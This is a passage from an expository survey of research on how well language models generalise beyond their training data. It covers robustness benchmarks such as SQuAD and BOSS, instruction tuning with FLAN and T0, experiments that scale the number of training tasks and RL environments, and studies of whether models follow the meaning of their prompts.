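code-davinci-002 and RoBERTa differ in size, training data and the way they learn the task. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, separated some of these differences by testing more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested GPT-2 and openly available models of the same type, such as GPT-J and OPT-175B, but not GPT-3.

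The reference test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The shifted data were fifteen other datasets, with sources ranging from Amazon reviews to medical articles. The team calculated effective robustness as in the image studies, using fully fine-tuned models as the baseline. Among the fine-tuned models, neither architecture nor methods designed to improve robustness changed effective robustness. Size was not strongly related to it in fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models.

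How a model learned the task did matter. Models that worked from a task description alone or from examples in the prompt were clearly above the trend for fine-tuned models. When the team increased the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT-type models from 16 to 1,024, accuracy on SQuAD rose with each increase and effective robustness fell. These models had already gone through broad pre-training, so pre-training alone did not guarantee robustness.

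Fine-tuned models that wrote the answer as text, as they had in pre-training, were more robust than those with a new output layer that marked where the answer begins and ends in the passage. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that keeping the original output preserves some of the zero-shot model's robustness. This is among the better evidence for the language interface, although it concerns the form of the answer. The difference could also have a simpler explanation than anything special about words, because a new layer has to learn everything from SQuAD.

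Shi and colleagues' objection to a single reference test applies here too, because SQuAD is the training distribution for the fine-tuned models but not for the zero-shot ones. The best fine-tuned model and the best prompted model had similar accuracy on the 15 shifted datasets, even though the fine-tuned one was more than 10 points better on SQuAD. A user with shifted questions would therefore have gained little from choosing the prompted model, even though it counts as more "robust". On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with search results as context, most prompted models had no robustness advantage, and only GPT-J and OPT-175B stayed above the trend.

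### Five tasks on the BOSS benchmark

All of that evidence concerns question answering. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a wider benchmark called BOSS, which covers five tasks. Each task has one large dataset for training and reference and three others as shifted data. The first figure in each table cell is for a small model fine-tuned on the reference dataset, and the second is for text-davinci-003 prompted with examples from that dataset. Figures are accuracy or F1, a score that penalizes both missed and false answers.

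| Task | Reference test | Shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon 90.9 / 84.6 | DynaSent 47.4 / 74.9; SemEval 49.9 / 68.9; SST 75.2 / 77.2 |
| Toxic comments | Civil Comments 88.6 / 78.2 | AdvCivil 50.7 / 66.0; Implicit Hate 62.3 / 62.0; ToxiGen 65.7 / 77.0 |
| Inference | MNLI 89.4 / 71.2 | ANLI 36.2 / 50.9; ContractNLI 37.1 / 55.3; WANLI 63.3 / 53.3 |
| Names of people, places and so on | Few-NERD 79.9 / 48.6 | CoNLL 69.1 / 57.1; E-NER 48.0 / 46.3; WNUT 45.5 / 42.1 |
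| Question answering | SQuAD 93.1 / 82.3 | AdversarialQA 51.2 / 57.6; NewsQA 63.8 / 54.8; SearchQA 37.5 / 69.6 |

The fine-tuned models did best on all five reference tests, and text-davinci-003 did best on nine of the 15 shifted ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are better for data like the training data and that prompted large models are better for shifted data.

The choice of datasets favours that conclusion. Among candidates from the same kind of source, the team preferred the dataset on which a fine-tuned model lost the most accuracy. Four of the 15 shifted sets (DynaSent, AdvCivil, ANLI and AdversarialQA) also contain examples that people or programs designed to fool a model, and text-davinci-003 led on all four by 6 to 28 points. CounterAnimal had the same flaw. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because text-davinci-003 also led by 19 points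 on tweets (SemEval) and 32 on quiz questions (SearchQA).

The fine-tuned models did better on every test of finding names. This task has detailed conventions, such as whether "Olympic Games" counts as a name and where the name starts. A model can learn them more easily from thousands of labelled sentences than from a prompt. Such conventions partly explain why a specialised model is biased towards its own dataset, but some of them evidently carried over to the other datasets. The language interface also hindered weaker models, and Meta's LLaMA-7B scored less than 1 on all four test sets.

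BOSS also includes a rough test of multitask training. T0 is T5 trained further on many tasks written as prompts. With three billion parameters and no examples, T0 scored 80.8 on SQuAD and 54.2 on NewsQA, while T5 of the same size scored 46.6 and 21.4. On ANLI, T0 scored 35.0 and T5 scored 33.5, both close to chance. The added tasks thus brought large gains on new data for question answering, which was among T0's training tasks, but hardly any on ANLI, the hardest test of inference, which was not.

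Some fine-tuned models fare better than these comparisons suggest. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports 14 pairs of training and shifted test sets on which a fine-tuned model with more than 90% accuracy on ordinary test data did not break down. The paper also argues that many older robustness problems remain unsolved, so results depend heavily on which pair is tested.

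### Whether later variants were more robust

Chen, Ye and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on 21 datasets in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023), using software that altered the test examples in 66 ways. Average performance fell by up to 35.74% on inference and 43.59% on sentiment analysis. The model was much more stable on reading comprehension. The table gives F1 scores on SQuAD, with three examples in the prompt for the GPT models. One of the two alterations in the table adds a distracting sentence to the passage, and the other rewords the question by translating it into another language and back.

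| Model | Original | Distracting sentence | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 85.4 | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 82.7 | 62.0 | 75.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.6 | 68.0 | 82.1 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 87.1 | 32.5 | 79.4 |
| LUKE, fine-tuned | 95.2 | 57.5 | 87.9 |

Adding a distracting sentence lowered BERT's score by about 55 points and that of text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, by about 22. This fits the multitask argument, because looking for a sentence that resembles the question is a shortcut that works on SQuAD but is less useful elsewhere. But GPT-3.5's robustness did not extend to reworded questions, which lowered BERT's score by 7.7 points and text-davinci-003's by 7.5. LUKE, a specialised model, lost slightly less than either.

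The GPT models also did not become steadily more robust. The loss from a distracting sentence was 20 points for text-davinci-001, 21 for its successor and 22 for text-davinci-003. Ye and colleagues found much the same when they reversed the opinion that a laptop review expressed about one feature, such as the keyboard, and asked for the new opinion. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy fell by between 30 and 37 points for all five variants they compared. The two most recent, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, had the largest losses. Across most tasks, Ye and colleagues saw little difference in robustness between more and less capable variants. (They tested some variants on only 100 examples per dataset, so small differences mean little.)

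Chen and colleagues suspect that instruction training brings back some of the problems of fine-tuning, because it is also supervised training on particular tasks with particular labels. They saw a possible sign of this when they asked text-davinci-003 whether film reviews were positive or negative. It often answered "neutral", which was not one of the choices. The model may have learned this label from other sentiment tasks, in which case training on more tasks had taught it a label that was wrong for this one.

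### Customer requests compared with public task collections

A larger collection of training tasks is also not necessarily a more useful one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0's training data, two public collections of language tasks rewritten as instructions. People then compared the resulting models' outputs with those of InstructGPT, which had learned from requests by OpenAI's customers and from contractors' prompts and ratings.

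On customer requests, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN version's 78% of the time and to the T0 version's 79% of the time. The original GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt did about as well as the FLAN and T0 versions. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks in the public collections, which are mostly ones that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

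InstructGPT had trained on requests of the same kind as the test, so the preference for its answers is not evidence that it generalises better. The result does show that training on dozens of tasks, all in natural language, prepared a model poorly for other kinds of request. The theory of task diversity would predict this, since classification tasks, however many, don't train the features needed to write a story. Although people preferred InstructGPT's answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered its accuracy on several public datasets, including SQuAD and DROP. Mixing in some of the original pre-training reduced these declines, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP and on a later version of SQuAD.

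### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that tests designed for people may miss weaknesses specific to systems trained to predict the next word of web text. They predict that such a system will do better on tasks that are common in that text and when the correct answer is a probable string of words, even if the task has one exact answer and probability should be irrelevant.

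"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 simple tasks, including decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is often used to hide spoilers online and is over 100 times more common in web text than a shift of 12, although the two are equally difficult. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made mistakes when multiplying the same number by 7/5 and adding 31.

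| Task for GPT-4 | Easier condition | Accuracy | Harder condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Decode a cipher | Probable answer | 51% | Improbable answer | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable answer | 97% | Improbable answer | 53% |
| Encode a cipher | Probable input | 21% | Improbable input | 11% |

Bayes' rule shows how the probability of an answer can affect an exact task. For an input x and a possible answer y,

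P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y).

If a model applied the cipher perfectly, P(x | y) would be zero for every wrong answer, and P(y), the probability of the answer as ordinary text, could not change the result. If the model applies the cipher imprecisely, P(y) can change which answer it prefers. For example, if the right answer fits the coded message 50 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more likely as text, the model will prefer the wrong answer by 20 to 1.

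These results are evidence against a strong version of the argument that training on many tasks and a common language interface make models robust. The instruction "Shift each letter 12 positions backward" fully specifies the task, and GPT-4 had trained on a huge range of text. Yet its accuracy still depended on how common the task was, much as CLIP's accuracy on drawings depended on having seen drawings. However, McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected trouble, so the size of the effects doesn't show how often users would encounter them. They also left the effects of instruction training for later work.

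In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) repeated the tests on o1. It found that o1 did substantially better than earlier models on many of them. The model still did better with common tasks and probable answers, though this pattern was weaker than in earlier models.

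### Tasks built to be new

Those results do not establish a limit on what language models can do with unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small game-like environments. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that people can solve all of the environments, while the best AI model at the time of release scored 0.50%.

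Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context, Astra scored 99.9%. The first score is fairer for comparing models, because the second measures the model together with OpenAI's software. Anyone extrapolating from GPT-4's trouble with a shift of 12 would have thought either score very unlikely.

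ARC-AGI-3 therefore gives strong evidence that a general model can succeed at tasks it has not seen in exactly that form. It is weak evidence that a language interface is the cause, because the games do not state the task in words. It also cannot show whether the number of training tasks mattered. The test environments are not public, but a developer can train a model on similar games, which would be like adding drawings to CLIP's training data. OpenAI has not published Astra's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it was trained on such games.

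The same problem affects nearly every comparison with GPT-3's successors. Yuan and colleagues concede that it is unclear which of their datasets are out of distribution for the large models, and that the only certain shift is to data published after the training data were collected. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) only assumes that its two shifted datasets are new to the models it tests. Brown and colleagues could at least search GPT-3's training corpus, and found that a bug had left some test examples in it.

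Even when a test is certainly new, researchers cannot tell from a better score alone what caused the improvement. On PAWS, code-davinci-002 scored 31 points higher than text-davinci-001. The two models differ in whether they trained heavily on code, whether they had instruction training, and probably in the amount and recency of their training text. Any of these differences could explain the gain, and so could copies of PAWS in the training data, because the test had been public since 2019. To attribute a gain to the number of tasks or the use of language, researchers need models that differ only in that respect, and a company's successive releases almost never meet that condition.

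## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

A cleaner test starts from one pre-trained language model and varies only the tasks that researchers add to its training. Researchers can do this with instruction tuning, which trains a language model further on many tasks written as instructions with answers. They can then test the model on tasks they held out. Most of these experiments measure success on new tasks, and few check whether the model has stopped using shortcuts, so they test only part of the argument.

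### How a dataset becomes an instruction

Two teams developed instruction tuning on a large scale in 2021. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model called FLAN, and *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* introduced one called T0. Each team took 62 existing datasets covering 12 kinds of task and wrote templates that turn every example into a request.

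For natural language inference, the T0 paper gives the template "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" The possible answers are "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neutral and "no" for contradiction. A program fills in the blanks. For the earlier pair of sentences about the lawyer and the judge, the model reads "If 'The lawyer thanked the judge' is true, is it also true that 'The judge thanked the lawyer'?" Training then raises the probability of "maybe".

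Researchers write several templates for each dataset so that the wording of a task varies. Wei and colleagues wrote ten per dataset, including up to three that reverse the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. T0's developers invited other researchers to contribute templates and encouraged them to vary their style. One of the resulting prompts is written as if by an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two questions.

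Researchers usually score a classification task by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers. This can go wrong when an answer has many synonyms. Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 35%, "yes" 30%, and "yeah" and "correct" a combined 25%. The comparison picks "no", although most of the probability is on some form of yes. FLAN's prompts therefore list the permitted answers.

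Choosing held-out tasks takes more care, because a model may have trained on the same task in a different dataset. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as new only if training had left out every dataset of the same kind, so they had to train a separate model for each kind of task they tested. When they tested inference, they also left out paraphrase datasets because they considered them too similar. T0's developers trained one main model and held out four kinds of task: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. They trained it on paraphrase datasets, so inference was less new to T0 than to FLAN.

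### First results from FLAN and T0

FLAN is an instruction-tuned version of LaMDA-PT, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters. It did better than zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, using the template that had done best on each dataset's development data. LaMDA-PT and GPT-3 were pre-trained differently, so comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT is more informative about the effect of instruction tuning. FLAN also did better than LaMDA-PT on most datasets.

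Wei and colleagues then held out inference, common-sense reasoning and trivia questions, and added the seven remaining groups of tasks to the training one at a time, starting with the largest. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with every group except sentiment analysis and had not levelled off by the seventh. But they tried only one order, so the experiment cannot show whether two or three well-chosen groups would have done as well as all seven.

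T0 has 11 billion parameters, about one sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. It also scored higher on all 11 than the version of T5 it started from. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* that T0 averaged 60.8% over the 11 datasets and GPT-3 averaged 59.0%. The margins on individual datasets were uneven, with T0 17 points ahead on one inference dataset and 45 points behind on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short description.

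Enlarging T0's training collection, from 39 datasets to 49 and then to 55, raised the median score on all five held-out datasets each time. The added datasets came from benchmarks that researchers often use to test language models, so the kind of training data changed along with the number of datasets.

### Instructions compared with task names

Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN's gains came from the extra tasks alone by training two more models on the same datasets without instructions. One model's training examples had a tag such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]" in place of the instruction, and the other's had only the input and the answer. Both models did substantially worse than FLAN on four held-out groups of tasks.

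This is the most direct evidence so far for the language interface. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model trained without instructions or tags, because it was first given instructions in the test. But Wei and colleagues tested the model trained with tags on both tags and instructions, and it still did worse than the model trained with instructions. An instruction for an unfamiliar task consists mostly of familiar words, whereas a tag for an unfamiliar dataset gives the model little information about what to do. This advantage exists only when the task is new. When Fang and colleagues put ImageNet's class labels into sentences, the task stayed the same and the model's accuracy on shifted images did not improve.

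Instructions can also lower accuracy. On seven datasets that present common-sense or pronoun questions as unfinished sentences, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three. Wei and colleagues suggest that an instruction is redundant when the task is already to continue a text. Removing the instructions from HellaSwag prompts raised T0's median accuracy from 33.7% to 57.9%, so more than half of T0's gap with GPT-3 on that dataset came from how the prompt presented the task.

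The two teams got different results for small models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made FLAN models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on held-out tasks. They suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the models' capacity. Under the elimination argument, a small model should instead benefit more, because it has less room for separate shortcuts. T0's developers found improvements with only 3 billion parameters, so instruction tuning does not always harm small models. They cite their model's different pre-training and more varied prompts as possible reasons for the difference.

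### Where extra tasks stop helping

In *Muppet*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained language models on about 50 datasets before fine-tuning them on individual tasks. This extra stage lowered final performance when it used only a few datasets, but above roughly 15, performance rose with each added dataset. The models had separate output layers for different datasets, so the benefit did not depend on a language interface.

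Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) then assembled more than 1,600 tasks with written instructions in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. Performance on new tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, so going from 50 tasks to 100 would help about as much as going from 400 to 800. Adding examples of the same task helped much less, and the benefit had largely run out by 64 examples per task. This fits Maurer and colleagues' error bound for new tasks.

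Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, training models of up to 540 billion parameters, called Flan-PaLM, on about 1,800 tasks. Most of the improvement came from the first 282 tasks. Even their model with 8 billion parameters improved, unlike FLAN's model of that size.

They offer two explanations for the flattening. The later tasks may have been too similar to the earlier ones, in which case more varied tasks would bring further gains. Or instruction tuning may mainly teach a model to express what it already learned in pre-training. A few hundred tasks would then be enough to teach the model how to respond, and any shortcuts it learned in pre-training could remain.

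### A controlled test with rewriting rules

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) separated the number of tasks from the amount and kind of text by making every task a rule for rewriting strings of letters. A rule applies only to the first match, so "replace ab with xy" turns "cabdab" into "cxydab". They trained small transformers from scratch on a million examples and tested them on rules not in the training data.

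The total number of examples stayed fixed, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, even with more than 3,000 examples per rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change was abrupt and happened somewhere around 400 to 500 rules. Raventós and colleagues found a similar threshold in their regression experiments.

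Training on many similar rules was not enough for models to generalise to different ones. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, every training rule involved letters in blocks, such as "aaabbbccc". The models could apply new rules of that type but scored zero on rules with less regular strings. Adding repeated patterns such as "abcabc" did not help. When mirrored patterns such as "abccba" were also added, the models began to generalise to unrestricted strings, provided they were trained on enough rules.

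Variety in the inputs also mattered. In another test, the letters to be replaced could occur up to 20 times in a string. With 500 rules, models trained on strings that all had the same number of occurrences scored at most 7%, while a model trained on a mixture of five numbers of occurrences scored 62%.

Real collections also contain far more examples of some tasks than of others. When a few rules supplied most of the examples, performance dropped steeply with 1,000 rules but only slightly with 10,000 or more, presumably because enough rules still had a useful number of examples.

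The experiment isolates the effect of the number and variety of tasks better than FLAN or T0 did, but its tasks are much simpler. Each rule has one exact answer, and the training data contain no accidental cues such as word overlap. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar benefit from more instructions when they fine-tuned a pre-trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement. Neither result is evidence that 400 is the right number of tasks for a general language model.

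### One well-chosen task

Jang and colleagues challenged the emphasis on the number of training tasks by training 296 models, each on a single prompt (one dataset with one template). They used T0's training datasets, with two small changes, and the same 3-billion-parameter base model as T0-3B, the smaller version of T0. Seven of the models beat T0-3B on average across the 11 held-out datasets.

The best of these models was trained only on Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. It averaged 54.6%, compared with 51.4% for T0-3B.

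| Held-out task | T0-3B | Trained on Cosmos QA only |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (5 datasets) | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Sentence completion (3) | 62.4 | 76.8 |
| Pronoun reference (2) | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| Word senses (1) | 51.3 | 49.0 |
| All 11 | 51.4 | 54.6 |

The single-task model beats T0-3B only on sentence completion, where choosing a plausible ending resembles choosing a plausible answer about an everyday situation. Instructions are also known to have hurt T0 on one of the three sentence-completion datasets. On the other eight datasets, T0-3B leads by an average of one point.

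Jang and colleagues also identified the best model by its scores on the test datasets, which favours it. A fairer method automatically picks the model whose training examples look most similar to 32 unlabelled examples of the new task. This scored 53.5%, still slightly better than T0-3B. Picking the best model for every dataset with hindsight would have given 63.4%, which shows that the score depends heavily on finding a relevant task. Of the 296 single-task models, 289 did not beat T0-3B, so someone who doesn't know which new tasks to expect would be safer with the multitask model.

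Multitask training also lowered accuracy on tasks seen in training. On T0's training tasks, automatically picking a model trained on a single task gave accuracy 10.4% higher than T0-3B's. Researchers call this negative transfer, where learning some tasks makes a model worse at others.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check

FLAN and T0 learned by imitating correct answers. Much recent work instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Each task is called an environment. For example, an environment for sorting numbers generates lists and checks the model's answers. It never runs out of examples, so researchers can start with a single task and still have enough data before they add more tasks.

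In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments by hand, including puzzles, integrals and programming contest problems. Each environment gets harder when the model solves at least 90% of the hardest current problems. The researchers trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each larger set containing the smaller ones, and tested them on 50 held-out environments. All four models did better on the held-out environments as the number of training environments grew.

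This is good evidence that more tasks can help with new tasks of a similar kind, since the training set-up was otherwise identical. It is weaker evidence about more distant tasks, because the same team wrote the training and test environments from the same kinds of sources. The nested sets also reflect only one choice of which environments to add first.

Zeng and colleagues then used all 400 environments to train a small reasoning model that had stopped improving on its original data. Its average over six standard benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation. The new environments did not imitate the benchmarks, so some of what the model learned carried over to different problems. The new training also changed the content of the problems and introduced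 adjustable difficulty, so the gain cannot be attributed to the number of environments alone. In a separate test with 256 environments, fixing the range of difficulty gave consistently worse results than adjusting it.

In a similar experiment, described in *Forge* (2026), Li, Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on some or all of ten optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. They then tested it on five benchmarks for logic, mathematics, science and following instructions.

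| Number of training problems | Average on the five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 (the original model) | 50.4 |
| 1 (shortest route) | 52.9 |
| 3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 52.9 |
| 7 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 53.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that task diversity matters more for generalisation than the quantity of data, but their results give this little support. Training on one problem produced 2.5 of the 3.2 points gained, and going from three problems to ten added only 0.6. The figure for one problem is the best of six runs, which differed in the mix and order of easy and hard examples and ranged from 51.5 to 52.9. The choice of training schedule therefore made more difference than going from three problems to ten.

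The training method mattered far more. Training the same model to imitate good solutions to all ten problems lowered its average on the five benchmarks from 50.4 to 38.4, while reinforcement learning on the same kinds of problem raised it to 53.6. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the solutions came from a larger model and the two methods used different amounts of data. Still, a 15-point gap between two models trained on the same ten tasks is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tasks determine how well a model generalises.

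### What different counts measure

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under fixed rules, or building worlds with new rules. Only building worlds with new rules tests whether a model can adapt when, for example, a button has a different effect.

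Several 2026 experiments found that agents improved when trained in more environments. *CUA-Gym* (2026) compared 3,000 demonstrations spread over 10 computer environments with 3,000 spread over 80. The wider spread brought a gain the paper calls "modest" on a standard test of computer use. In *EnvFactory* (2026), three models improved on a tool-use test as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second gain was smaller, which the paper interprets as diminishing returns, but the second step added only 10 environments, while the first added 25.

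Other comparisons change more than the number of tasks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that 20,000 artificial problems from four environments prepared a model better for mathematics than 25,000 real programming-contest problems. In the four environments, the model worked out a program, its input or its output, or searched for inputs that expose errors. The experiment both increased the number of environments and replaced real problems with artificial ones, so the gain may come from those particular exercises rather than the number of environments.

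### When more environments do harm

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 environments in which a model has to act on what it sees in images. When they increased the number of environments while keeping total computation fixed, performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

To find out why, they made a second version of a set of environments, replacing the images with text descriptions. In each version, they compared one model trained on all the environments with separate models trained on one environment each. Mixed training lowered average performance from 70.4 to 69.5 with text (a relative loss of 1.3%) and from 48.4 to 43.2 with images (10.7%). Both versions had the same underlying tasks, so conflicts between the tasks' rules cannot explain why the loss was larger with images.

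This result gives some support to the idea that a common language helps a model transfer what it learns between tasks. A simpler explanation is that the models read text much better than they interpret images, as the scores of the separate models suggest. When a model misreads an image, its training signal becomes less reliable in every environment.

Zhu and colleagues measured conflict between two environments by comparing their gradients, the directions in which each would change the model's parameters. If the gradients are opposed, a training step that improves the model in one environment makes it worse in the other. Opposed gradients were more common with images than with text.

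They then looked for a smaller and better collection. They identified 72 core abilities, such as finding a target's position, from records of attempts at each environment. Their method adds one environment at a time, rewarding those that require new abilities and penalising those that duplicate or conflict with earlier choices, and it stopped at 30 environments. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on environments outside its training set. The first column of figures is the success rate on tasks that take one response, and the second is a normalised score on tasks that take several.

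| Training environments | One response | Several responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 drawn evenly from existing categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen for their abilities | 21.0 | 12.2 |

On new tasks that take several responses, the model trained on all 200 environments scored slightly lower than the model without this training. Training on the 30 chosen environments improved both scores, and with an 8-billion-parameter model it also worked better than training on all 200. Without the check for conflicts, the score on tasks that take several responses fell to 6.8. The advantage of the smaller collection fits Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory of task diversity.

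But because total computation was fixed, each of the 200 environments got less than a sixth of the training that each of the 30 did. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may have had too little. With more computation, training on the full collection might work as well as training on the 30.

### Varied solutions to the same tasks

Variety can also come from different ways of solving one task. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) trained models to imitate puzzle solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. They varied the number of puzzle environments in the first stage (16 or 399) and the number of teacher models that wrote the solutions, while keeping the number of solutions constant.

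One experiment tested a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles from a different collection than its training tasks, so it measured generalisation. Training on solutions from twelve teachers instead of one raised the share of puzzles solved within 64 attempts by about 18 points. Increasing the number of training environments from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point when the model learned from the more varied solutions of twelve teachers.

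A group of twelve teachers might help only because it includes some better ones, so the team also took all solutions from a single model and selected either varied or similar ones. Selecting varied solutions raised the average share of problems solved within eight attempts by 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points across ten mathematics benchmarks.

They suggest that a model with more varied methods gets more useful feedback during reinforcement learning. The type they used compares several attempts at the same problem, and it learns nothing from the scores if all attempts succeed or all fail. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

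1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that eight attempts give mixed results, with both successes and failures, is about 99% for p = 0.5 but only 8% for p = 0.01. A model that knows only one method may have almost no chance on a problem that needs another. Before reinforcement learning began, the model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 54.7% of 64 sample problems, compared with 46.9% for the model trained on similar ones. The explanation is plausible, but the difference is only five problems, so it needs a larger test.

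### Training tasks chosen with tests in view

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI models generalise much worse than people do. He suggested that companies design reinforcement-learning environments with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models do so well on tests but still make surprising mistakes in ordinary use. If so, a company could keep adding environments and raise its models' scores without making them more reliable elsewhere.

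Companies do not publish their full lists of training environments, so outsiders cannot check how common this is. Some public experiments have the weakness he describes, since they both train and test on tool use. The 3.37-point gain in *RLVE* is evidence that environments unrelated to a benchmark can help too, though the gain is small. His comparison with people has become harder to assess since GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

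### Shortcuts in collections of robot data

Training on a large collection of tasks can create shortcuts in robot policies, the networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace these shortcuts to two properties of collections such as Open X-Embodiment, which combines datasets that many laboratories recorded separately. Each dataset has little variety, and the datasets differ greatly from one another. Suppose one laboratory always films from the left and records robots picking up cups, while another films from the right and records them opening drawers. A policy can then tell from the camera angle which movement to make and ignore the instruction. Adding a third laboratory with its own angle and task would not remove the shortcut. Recording both tasks from both angles would, because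 the policy would then have to use the instruction to tell the tasks apart. Xing and colleagues found that carefully chosen changes to the existing data can also reduce the reliance on shortcuts when new recordings are impractical.

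## Experiments that vary the wording of instructions

A robot policy that can identify its task from the camera angle does not need to use the instruction. A language model may not need to either, if the input format or a few worked examples already show what the task is. Researchers can test whether a model uses an instruction's meaning by changing only the instruction. If it does, its answers should stay the same when the instruction is paraphrased and change when the instruction's meaning changes.

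### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference. Some described the task correctly, for example as deciding whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Misleading templates described a different task, such as deciding whether the hypothesis paraphrases the premise or whether the text is sports news. Irrelevant templates put an unrelated sentence, such as a tip about cooking stock, between the premise and the hypothesis. The correct answers were always the inference labels, so a model that followed a misleading template should have scored badly.

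With up to 256 labelled examples, every model learned as fast from irrelevant templates as from proper instructions. This included GPT-3, which saw its examples in the prompt. Every model did worse with at least one of the two kinds of misleading template, but there was no consistent pattern in which kind. The choice of answer words mattered more than the instruction, and "yes" and "no" worked best.

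However, labelled examples reveal the task. A person who saw 32 sentence pairs marked "yes" or "no" might work out the rule and ignore an odd question about sports. Zero-shot results, where the models see no examples, are therefore a fairer test, but most of the models, including GPT-3, barely beat guessing. Only T0 did well enough for its results to be informative. The 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading templates as with proper ones, even though it had trained on hundreds of templates for other tasks.

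### Stripped definitions and false examples

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) altered the instructions used to train a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Super-NaturalInstructions, where each task comes with a written definition and worked examples. They cut the definition down to a list of permitted labels for classification tasks and removed it for most other tasks. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well on new tasks as models with full definitions.

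In another experiment, they kept the definitions but trained with worked examples that had the right format but wrong answers. With up to 50 training items per task, the wrong answers made almost no difference. With 200, models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

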